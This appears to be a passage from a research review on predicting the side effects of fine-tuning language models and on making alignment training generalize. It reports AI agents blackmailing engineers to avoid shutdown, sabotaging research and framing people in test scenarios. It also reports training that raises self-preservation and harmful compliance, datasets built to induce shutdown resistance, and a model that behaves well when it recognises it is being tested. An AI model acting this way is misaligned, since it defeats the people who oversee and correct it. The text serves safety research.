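The traits include sycophancy, narcissism, power-seeking, cooperation and caring about animals. Some concern how a model describes itself, such as claiming to be sentient, and others concern how it reasons, such as how certain it sounds. Each trait has 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, and each question has one answer that strongly shows the trait and one that doesn't. An answer written to sound narcissistic may also sound certain, so Hunter and colleagues scored every answer on all the other traits. They replaced questions whose two answers differed too much on more than one other trait.

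They strengthened each trait in four ways: a system prompt telling the model to show the trait, eight examples of it in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each question and learned to favour the ones that a judge scored highest for the trait.

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before assistant training), and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Two of the methods were each missing for one model, leaving 240 combinations of trait, method and model.

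Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = z(B after strengthening A) − z(B in the original model)

To calculate z, Hunter and colleagues convert each score s to log[(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)], average the results over the test questions, and divide by a standard deviation to make traits comparable. The logarithm stretches both ends of the scale. Before the division, a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 0.40, while a rise from 90 to 99 counts as 2.04.

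Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of the 240 combinations from the analysis because the method hardly changed the trait it was supposed to strengthen. In the rest, other traits typically changed by about a quarter as much as the intended one. Fine-tuning failed to strengthen agreeableness and caring about the user in two of the three models, so the study has less evidence about the side effects of training those traits.

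### Which forecasts came closest

Hunter and colleagues scored each forecast by its rank correlation with the measured spillover across all pairs of different traits. The table shows results for supervised fine-tuning.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 | Training runs on other models |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 | A prompt for each trait, but no training |
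| Average spillover from training other traits | 0.58 | Other training runs on the same model |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 | A training run with rewards for the same trait |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | About 0.35 at best | Descriptions of the traits and tests |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 | A few training runs on the same model |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 | Published psychology |
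| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 | Questions to the model |
| Symmetry | 0.18 | Training runs for the trait to be forecast |

The best predictor of how training affects one model is how the same training affected others. Mukherjee and colleagues' lines for unsafe advice and sycophancy also relied on other models. The correlation of 0.71 may be somewhat inflated, though, because two of the three models are versions of the same one. All three also trained on the same answers, which carry more than the intended trait. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary answers written by other models. Its traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for one writer, 0.71 for another, and 0.38, no better than chance, for a third. Some of the agreement between models may therefore come from habits in the shared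 answers. This matters only if a developer plans to write a new dataset instead of using the same one.

A system prompt can substitute for fine-tuning and takes little compute. The developer tells the model to be narcissistic, for instance, and measures what else changes. Examples in the prompt were less reliable than system prompts, predicting the effects of fine-tuning well for the base version of Qwen (0.67) but badly for the assistant version (0.16).

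Claude could read all the questions and scoring rules but no results. Hunter and colleagues gave it ten sets of instructions, most of which described a theory of how fine-tuning generalizes. The correlations ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly did better than leaving the forecasting method up to Claude.

In one of these conditions, Claude assumed that spillover follows the correlations between human traits. Narcissistic people tend to score low on honesty and humility, so the forecast was that training either trait would lower the other by 0.60. Training honesty and humility did lower narcissism by 0.59, but training narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. A correlation can't predict this difference because it is the same in both directions, while spillover can be much stronger in one. The forecasts based on human correlations also missed some large effects.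 For example, training a model to sound certain lowered its agreeableness by 2.2, when the forecast was about zero.

Forecasts that assume training A changes B as much as training B changes A fail for the same reason. If the assumption were true, a developer could train a harmful trait into a test model, see which useful traits changed, and learn which kinds of useful training to worry about. But the correlation between the two effects is 0.18, so this method would miss most of the training that matters.

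### Drift

One forecast in the table predicts how training trait A will change trait B by averaging the changes in B after training every trait except A and B. It uses no information about A, yet its correlation of 0.58 equals that of system prompts. Hunter and colleagues use "drift" to mean the change in B that is common to training on different traits.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on one trait after another tended to make it claim sentience more (by 0.72 on average), comply with more harmful requests (0.56) and care less about the user (−0.99). Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base version and the assistant version. Fine-tuning on almost anything seems to undo part of the training that made the model an assistant, much as the forgetting explanation of emergent misalignment predicts.

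As a check, Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on three datasets that resembled the others but targeted no trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, traits moved about half as far as in typical spillover. Across the three models, the changes correlated with drift at 0.46, so neutral data reproduced only part of the drift.

Drift makes the other correlations harder to interpret. If several models lose some of the same assistant habits whatever they are trained on, their results will be similar even if the trait has no consistent side effects. Subtracting each model's drift before comparing forecasts would show how informative the forecasts are about the trait itself.

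### Reinforcement learning and benign traits

Side effects also depend on the training method. Spillover from reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The best predictor of spillover from reinforcement learning was again spillover from the same method in other models (0.63), followed by symmetry (0.56). The two methods may differ because a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, so it doesn't pick up the habits of whichever model wrote the fine-tuning examples. Hunter and colleagues did not test this. They consider the persona explanation broadly right, but note that it doesn't predict a difference between training methods.

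In the most worrying results, training a benign trait increased a harmful one. The table shows the largest such increases that Hunter and colleagues report for supervised fine-tuning, averaged over the three models. In each case, the harmful trait increased in all three models.

| Trait in training | Harmful trait that rose | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | 1.10 |
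| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.84 |
| Taking risks | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | 0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | 0.56 |

A company that trained its invoice assistant to cooperate more with managers would have reason to check whether it also became more willing to help with fraud. But drift probably accounts for some of these increases. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.56 in Qwen3.5-9B after training on an average trait, so much of the 0.84 rise after cooperation training may have little to do with cooperation. Cooperation training also reduced the models' care for the user by 0.52. This contradicts the human correlations, but the drop is smaller than Qwen's drift on that trait.

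Hunter and colleagues found three groups of traits that vary together. The groups were similar in all three models and account for about half of the variation. The first contains narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy and risk-taking. In the second, agreeableness and caring rise as punitiveness and spite fall. The third contains honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Self-preservation, the harmful trait that benign training raised most often, belongs to none of these groups, so a developer who monitored only one or two traits from each could easily miss it.

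### One run for each condition

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model with only one random seed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) show in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that a single run can be misleading. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three more did so with only one. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, the gap in alignment scores was 0.99 points out of 10 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger gap was significant.

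Random variation can't explain why whole tables of spillover agree across models, so the general pattern is fairly secure. Individual entries are less certain. For example, the 0.84 increase in harmful compliance after training on cooperation comes from three training runs, one for each model.

Spillover to other traits also depends on the length of training, so a forecast applies to a particular amount of training as well as a particular trait. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had mostly learned the task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, stopping after 8 of 40 steps kept 93 per cent of the coding skill with no significant misalignment.

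### Over 5,000 questions about fine-tuning

Most of the better forecasts in Hunter and colleagues' comparison required training something first. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by predicting side effects from the training data. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions, each combining one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy or power-seeking. For each question, the forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will meaningfully increase that failure.

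To find the true answers, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode. One option in each question shows the failure. Every model answered every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning. The increase counts only if it meets two conditions. It must be statistically significant, and it must be larger than

average increase after harmless fine-tuning + K × standard deviation of those increases

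The harmless datasets contain factual questions and answers on six subjects, including astronomy and law. Chen and colleagues chose K separately for each model so that harmless training would rarely cross the threshold. The second condition removes much of what Hunter and colleagues call drift, so a forecaster can't succeed just by knowing that fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's existing habits.

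The 426 test questions use datasets that the forecasters had not trained on and the five most capable of the 17 models. The failure increased in about 22 per cent of these cases. Chen and colleagues score forecasts mainly by Brier score and AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the failure increased, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the failure increased received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not, so guessing gives 0.5.

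| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' combined method | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the same four inputs | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Frontier models shown results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 | |
| Open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Frontier models prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 | |
| The model that is about to be fine-tuned | 0.448 | |

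The comparison gave 17 frontier models 100 training examples, a definition of the failure and the target model's current failure rate. It also gave them the rule for counting an increase, but not the threshold for each target model, which a developer wouldn't know before training either. Most ranked the cases only a little better than chance. On a version of the test with equal numbers of both outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 per cent.

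Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results from direct prompting in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automated search to build 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but induce behaviours such as resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers correctly predicted an induced behaviour in 63 per cent of trials and a frontier language model did so in 86 per cent, where guessing would be right half the time. These forecasters had to recognise which behaviour a dataset would induce, whereas Chen and colleagues' forecasters had to judge whether an increase would exceed a threshold that differs between models. A language model may be good at the first task and still do badly at the second.

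### Combining four inputs

Chen and colleagues' own method splits the forecast into parts. First, a language model with search tools reads samples from the dataset and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. A second model then reads the report and some raw examples and scores how coherently the data push towards each failure mode. A logistic regression combines four numbers:

- α, how often this failure mode increased in earlier training runs
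- γ, the dataset's score for this failure mode
- B, the dataset's highest score for any failure mode
- b, how often the model already shows this failure.

With each input measured in standard deviations from its average, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where

x = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

If every input is average, x is −1.97 and the forecast is 12 per cent. A dataset one standard deviation above average on both γ and B raises the forecast to 48 per cent. Because γ and B are almost perfectly correlated, the regression can split their joint effect between them in odd ways, and removing γ leaves the results practically unchanged. The negative weight on γ therefore doesn't mean that deceptive data make deception less likely.

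B has a large weight because the effects of harmful datasets spread broadly across failure modes. A dataset's highest score correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that increased, so data that push strongly towards one failure are more likely to increase others too.

The formula is better calibrated than GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model given the same inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the 0.173 that always forecasting 22 per cent would give.

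Much of the ranking accuracy comes from knowing how common each failure mode is, since past frequency alone gives an AUROC of 0.713. Past frequency can't help with choosing between datasets, though, because it is the same for all of them. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases with the same failure mode, adding the scores from reading the data raised AUROC from 0.700 to about 0.80.

The method captures much less about the model than about the dataset. For a given dataset and failure mode, only b varies between models, and its effect is small and statistically uncertain. Chen and colleagues describe their forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is.

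### Filtering data by the forecasts

A developer could also use these forecasts to clean a dataset before training. Chen and colleagues' procedure forecasts which failures the data will increase, has a language model remove the examples responsible, and repeats until no forecast is higher than it would be for harmless data. It removed 244 of 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. For comparison, they removed 244 conversations at random instead. The table shows how much fine-tuning increased the rate of misaligned choices, averaged over 15 failure modes.

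| Model | All the data | Filtered by forecast | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 points | 4.08 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 points | 1.04 points | 1.71 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 points | 0.73 points |

Filtering reduced misalignment in all three models, but in GPT-4.1, removing data at random reduced it more. Except in Qwen3.5-4B, the reductions were also under half a percentage point, which Chen and colleagues elsewhere treat as too small to matter. When another model probed GPT-4.1 for worrying behaviour in longer conversations, they found no clear advantage to filtering over leaving the data alone.

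UltraChat may contain little that needs removing. When Chen and colleagues replaced a tenth of it with sycophantic business advice, filtering lowered the added misalignment by 26 per cent in Qwen3.5-4B and 59 per cent in Nemotron. This is better evidence that the forecasts can guide filtering, although the researchers had added the bad examples themselves.

### Simulating training with average activations

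Some side effects of training leave no visible trace in the dataset's text, so reading it can't reveal them. In subliminal learning, a model told to love pandas writes number sequences, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer pandas too. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict such effects from a model's activations before it is trained on the data.

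First, they run the untrained model on the training examples and average its last-token activations at each layer l to get h̄(l). Li and colleagues found a training set's centroid in much the same way.

Next, they ask the model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the average to its activations a(l) at every layer:

new a(l) = a(l) + α × h̄(l)

The coefficient α sets the strength of the change. Finally, they sample answers, count how many show the behaviour, and use the count to forecast how often the model will show it after training.

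Wang and colleagues compared the forecasts for Qwen3-14B with the rates after real fine-tuning. The first four rows give the share of answers that name the item, and the others give the share of attacks that led to an unsafe answer.

| Training data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference for pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Hidden preference for the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
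| Hidden preference for Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Hidden preference for New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Harmless instructions that mention safety | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Harmless instructions that don't | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Secure code | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Insecure code | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |

The forecasts got the direction of change right in seven of the eight cases. They were close on size for two of the four preferences, but the sizes were often badly wrong. For the four preferences, the forecasts were off by an average of 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46.0 for predicting no change. For unsafe answers, they were off by an average of 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change. On these results, the method is better suited to flagging a dataset for closer inspection than to estimating a rate.

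The most instructive failed prediction was for New York City. Fine-tuning on normal data also made the preference for the city collapse to 0.8 per cent. The rate after biased training was slightly higher, so the hidden signal may have had a small effect in the predicted direction, but a general effect of fine-tuning overwhelmed it. Adding the average activations did not reproduce that general effect. Combining this method with a measurement of drift might have produced a better forecast.

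The choice of α is another weakness. With 128 examples of the Reagan data, the forecast was 18.2 per cent at α = 1, 20.0 per cent at α = 2, and 11.6 per cent at α = 3, where the model's answers started to break down. Wang and colleagues write in one place that they selected the best result over a range of values, and in another that they chose the largest α at which the model remained coherent. Only the second rule gives a real forecast, because a developer can apply it without knowing the outcome.

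With the instructions that mention safety, subtracting the average raised the rate of unsafe answers to 48.0 per cent, about as much as adding it did. If the average captured what the model learns from the data, subtracting it should have lowered the rate. With the other instructions, subtracting it left the rate nearly unchanged, which is closer to the expected result.

On Qwen3-14B, the method took around 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning. But it needs access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use it to study most commercial models.

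*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) predicts how steering one behaviour will affect another, without changing the model's activations. Steering strengthens a behaviour by adding a direction v to the activations. The method uses ordinary runs of the model to learn a matrix W, which predicts how the added direction changes as it passes through the network, and a direction r, which indicates the other behaviour. The predicted side effect is (Wv) · r. Extending this to fine-tuning would require knowing beforehand which direction the training will add.

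### The same training at different checkpoints

All these methods assume that a model's response to training is reasonably stable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by taking copies of a model saved at different points in its pre-training, called checkpoints, and fine-tuning each on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly from earlier to later checkpoints.

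Such changes can be abrupt, even on simple prompts. Wen and colleagues gave OLMo3-32B a list of easy sums whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. The model could either do the arithmetic or continue the sequence. After 2.17 trillion tokens of pre-training, it was right 81 per cent of the time. At 2.19 trillion it was never right, and at 2.21 trillion it was right 82 per cent of the time. Its scores on common benchmarks were stable throughout pre-training, so a developer watching only those would have missed these swings.

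Wen and colleagues found that one more training step hardly changed the model's answers, so the swings are not jitter from one update to the next. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not eliminate them. The researchers suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a problem compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which one the model uses.

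Differences in how well checkpoints generalize can survive later training. Wen and colleagues used their tests to pick one checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that generalized well and another at 4.9 trillion that generalized badly. They gave both the same further training, including some safety examples, and then tried attacks that write the first words of a harmful answer for the model. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53 per cent of these attacks and the later one 21 per cent.

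A forecast that uses only the training data gives the same answer for every checkpoint, so when the effect reverses between checkpoints, the forecast is wrong about at least one of them. Chen and colleagues' method has nearly the same limitation, because the only information it uses about a particular model is how often that model already misbehaves. This rate may be a poor predictor. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different pre-training all became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, even though some had misbehaved much less than others at first.

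General measures of a model's complexity don't reliably predict generalization either. Wen and colleagues tested several measures computed from activations or gradients. At the best layer, their average correlations with generalization ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, compared with about 0.4 for a random measure at its best layer.

Activations on the relevant prompts are more promising predictors. Zhang and colleagues partly predicted a model's answers after harmful fine-tuning from its activations before the fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues' method would also give a different forecast for each checkpoint. Applying both methods to checkpoints from before and after a reversal would show whether they can predict the change in direction. Hunter and colleagues' results suggest that finished models resemble one another more than these checkpoints do, but their study included only one version of each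 model. A developer who moves to a later checkpoint therefore can't assume that earlier measurements of spillover still apply.

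## Whether broader or more principled training carries goals further

Developers can't train a system on every situation it will meet. When they expect deployment to differ from training, they can add training cases that resemble the situations they worry about, or teach the reasons for good behaviour and hope these apply more widely. Anthropic has tried both on its Claude models.

### A gap in safety training

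In 2025, Anthropic described fictional scenarios in which AI agents from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute Claude's failures mainly to a gap in its training. The safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of conversations without tools. The researchers think that when the model had to act as an agent, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do.

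One result supporting this is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A name is a low-level feature that doesn't affect whether sabotage is wrong, but some of the model's good behaviour apparently depended on it.

Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour mainly with three tests, in which an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. Its pre-training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so its pre-training data could not have included that test.

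### Near copies of the test, or advice to users

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on near copies of the tests, but this helped surprisingly little. For this training, Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, and the researchers kept only the responses in which the assistant declined.

The researchers then generated new responses with instructions that told the model, for example, to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant still declined every time, but its responses now discussed why, and training on them worked much better.

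In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant responds in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. These conversations involve no tools and no threat to the assistant.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
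|---|---|---|
| No additional training | | 22% |
| Near copies, plain responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, responses that give reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | | 19% |

A forecaster who ranked the datasets by their resemblance to the tests would have expected the near copies to work best. The advice achieved the same result with about a twenty-eighth of the data. (The researchers' summary gives the rate after advice training as zero, but their detailed results imply about 1 per cent.)

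The last row of the table complicates this, because it shows that the advice hardly helped without a rewriting step. After drafting each piece of advice, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. The near copies did not go through this step, so the two datasets differ in the quality of their responses as well as in who faces the dilemma. Rewriting the near copies in the same way would show how much each difference matters.

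### Gains on a separate audit

A low score on the three tests could mean that a model has learned to behave well in general, or only in scenarios like these. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on near copies of the tests nearly eliminated misalignment on the tests but did not reduce it on the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score of the models they compared.

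Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on near copies of the blackmail tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which did not train on them. This evidence is weaker because the models differ in many other ways.

Besides wasting effort, training on near copies of a test lowers the score on that test without making the model much safer elsewhere, so the developer can no longer use the test to predict how the model will behave in new situations.

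### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching principles before any training on conversations. They generated documents that resemble ordinary pre-training text, some explaining the constitution and others telling stories about AIs that follow it. They continued pre-training a base model on these documents, then fine-tuned it on a small set of general conversations.

The stories were not about blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation with a user. They could show a character's thoughts as well as its actions, and the researchers wrote some to portray good mental health, such as setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would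 have worked.

Training on a large, well-made set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Training on advice produced a larger proportional drop, but the two experiments used different starting models, and the documents-and-stories result covers only blackmail.

A model might learn to recite a constitution without following it. Among models trained on different sets of documents, those that gave better answers to open questions about Claude's values also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had learned more than the wording. However, some models were trained on more text than others, which could have separately improved their answers and reduced blackmail. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they did not fully identify with the character in the documents.

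The benefit persisted through later training. The researchers gave several versions of a small model the same reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour, and the versions already trained on the documents continued to perform better than the others, including on a light version of the automated audit.

### A negative result from OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a less successful experiment. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action, trained another on documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and left a third out of this stage. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

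On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, though the differences were small. On more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about aligned AIs and the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests of agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, whether the AIs in the text behave well or badly.

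OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI made its choice, so including reasons isn't enough to make good behaviour generalize. The two companies' experiments differ in other ways that might matter. Anthropic's documents described one character in detail, and its later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which may have built on what the documents taught. OpenAI's copies clearly differed on only two conversational tests. One was blackmail, where the aligned documents helped, so a developer who tested only blackmail would have been too optimistic about the other tests.

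### Does alignment training usually generalize?

Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

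This is compatible with the results on advice. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets, several of which generalized badly. The version of the advice without rewriting has the same subject and format as the successful one, and a short description would not distinguish them. A forecaster therefore learns little from knowing that a developer trained a model on principles until someone measures how the model behaves on tests unlike the training data.

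### Widening the decisions and the contexts

The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for training on a wider range of cases and distinguishes two ways to do this. Developers can add new decisions, such as whether to help a user copy the model's weights to another computer, or whether to steer people towards a world they would like better. They can also vary the context by changing a scenario's details, length and setting while the right decision stays the same.

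The essay uses a network that recognizes forks to illustrate different kinds of unfamiliar case. If the training forks have three or five tines, a fork with four falls between familiar cases, and a fork with six falls outside their range in only one respect. A wooden fork with two tines, lit from behind and seen from below, is unfamiliar in several ways. More training examples can fill the gaps and widen the range they cover, much as random coin placement did for the CoinRun agent.

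Kutasov and colleagues changed only the context of training conversations that contained harmful requests. They added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions, but kept the user's requests the same, and the tools were never useful for those requests. Behaviour on the three tests improved slightly faster when they mixed these conversations into reinforcement learning. The difference was statistically significant, even though the added context had nothing to do with ethics.

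For text, it is hard to know which features to vary. A commenter on the essay says the space of possible texts is so large that covering even slightly more of it would spread the examples very thinly. The author replies that nobody knows which distinctions a model makes by default. A model trained to be honest might learn to be honest in general, or only when someone can tell whether it is lying. Both fit the training data if the graders can always tell.

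The author also worries about training that contradicts the rest of what a model learns. Suppose a developer trains a system to seek power ruthlessly and to reason well, then finally trains it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. A strong reasoner might later decide that this conclusion was a mistake, and training on more examples of it would not remove the conflict.

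### Learning to recognise a test

The most practical objection to training on artificial dilemmas is that a model may learn to recognise them. For example, an AI that is about to be replaced would rarely find evidence of a user's affair in its inbox during real use. If every training case of this kind looks staged, "behave well" and "behave well when the situation looks staged" fit the data equally well.

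*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers altered its activations to suppress that awareness and see how it would behave without it.

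Some commenters on the broadening essay conclude that training on artificial dilemmas caused Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. This is consistent with its training, since it was one of only two released models trained on near copies of the blackmail tests. But models can learn to spot tests in other ways, such as by reading about them. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they see the dilemmas, then measuring how each behaves with its awareness suppressed.

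Training on advice seems less likely to have this effect, because people often ask chatbots about difficult decisions. The objection still applies to how researchers measure its benefits, since an automated audit is also artificial. OpenAI's researchers raise the same concern about training on documents, which might make a model better at recognising tests without making it better behaved.

### Asking when the training data don't settle the answer

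Developers could have a system notice when its training leaves the answer open and ask someone, instead of trying to make it generalize correctly. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls this inductive ambiguity identification and illustrates it with an old parable about an army network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all the photographs of American tanks from cloudy days, so the network had learned to measure brightness. A better system would have noticed that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks under clouds and asked about one.

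In KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, the learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far. If they all give the same answer to a new case, the learner gives that answer; otherwise, it asks a person and drops the hypotheses that were wrong. Shah and colleagues' proposal for tracking several candidate goals works similarly.

The table applies this to the three rules that the invoice assistant may have learned.

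| Next invoice | "Looks like earlier ones" | "Any manager approved it" | "A manager other than the payee approved it" | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual layout, independent approver | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pays |
| New layout, independent approver | Hold | Pay | Pay | Asks, and learns to pay |
| Usual layout, self-approved | Dropped | Pay | Hold | Asks, and learns to hold |
| New layout, self-approved | Dropped | Dropped | Hold | Holds |

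Every question eliminates at least one rule, so an assistant that starts with three rules asks at most two questions. It never pays a self-approved invoice, even though its training included no such invoices.

The guarantee holds only if the correct rule is on the list. Suppose the company would also object to a manager approving a bill from their own spouse. None of the three rules covers spouses, and under all of them a bill with a familiar layout should be paid, so the assistant pays it without asking. Taylor and colleagues note that a version of KWIK learning without this assumption can need exponentially many answers from people, even for simple linear rules. Efficient methods existed only for simple kinds of hypothesis, and a neural network doesn't come with a list of the rules it might be following.

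### Conservative concepts

Taylor and colleagues also discuss systems that search for the best way to satisfy a concept. Suppose a system has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and must make screwdrivers cheaply. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which cost less to make. An ordinary classifier might work well on every object a person would show it and still fail here, because the system searches for objects that people would not have thought of.

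A conservative concept would exclude such edge cases, but it must still cover more than exact copies of the 10,000 examples. One option is to include only the cases that every remaining hypothesis accepts. The invoice assistant would then pay independently approved invoices in the usual layout and hold everything else, including the first legitimate bill from a foreign supplier. Taylor and colleagues say it is unclear whether people's intuitions about reasonable caution correspond to a single kind of concept.

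### Caution in practice

Later researchers have tried to get agents to ask for help or stop. In 2024, Trinh and colleagues gave agents in CoinRun and a maze game a mentor who knew the intended goal. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs worked poorly for deciding when to ask. The simpler rule of asking after a long time on a level without finishing it worked better.

Su and colleagues likewise found that detectors mostly missed unfamiliar breeds. A coin in a new place looks like any other coin. The simple rule works because an agent with the wrong goal gets stuck, but the invoice assistant would not get stuck, because it would pay the self-approved bill at once and move on to the next.

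Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) designed an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help in settings where some mistakes are irreversible. They proved that, over time, its performance approaches the mentor's while the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls towards zero. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and it is useful only if the mentor's judgement is worth matching.

Language models can also respond to a plain instruction. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) told agents that they could quit a task and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Average safety rose by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The agents could evidently recognise some risks they would otherwise have ignored, just as Gick and Holyoak's participants could use a story once they had a hint.

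Recognising an unclear case also requires describing it in the right terms, a central issue in an online debate about "value generalization". Proponents of this research programme argue that language models weigh concepts well but accept whatever description they receive. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 was given a story about a man who seizes "one of his fellows", described as small, pale and a bit stupid, and denies that the fellow is human. The model recognised the similarity to the story of Diogenes, who held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped, but it didn't consider the possibility that the fellow was a chicken.

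Critics reply that someone watching the scene would see the bird, while the model had only a few misleading words. They also expect that developers can train away any particular failure of this sort. Proponents answer that every fix leaves new unfamiliar cases. The invoice assistant has the same difficulty if another program first summarizes each bill as "approved by a manager", because the summary removes the fact the assistant would need to ask about.

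### When there may be no correct answer

All these methods assume that a person could supply the right answer. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith questions whether this is true for some concepts. He describes much of philosophy as working out how a concept applies to unusual cases, by adjusting general principles and intuitions about examples until they fit together. A system that encounters new situations has to do something similar.

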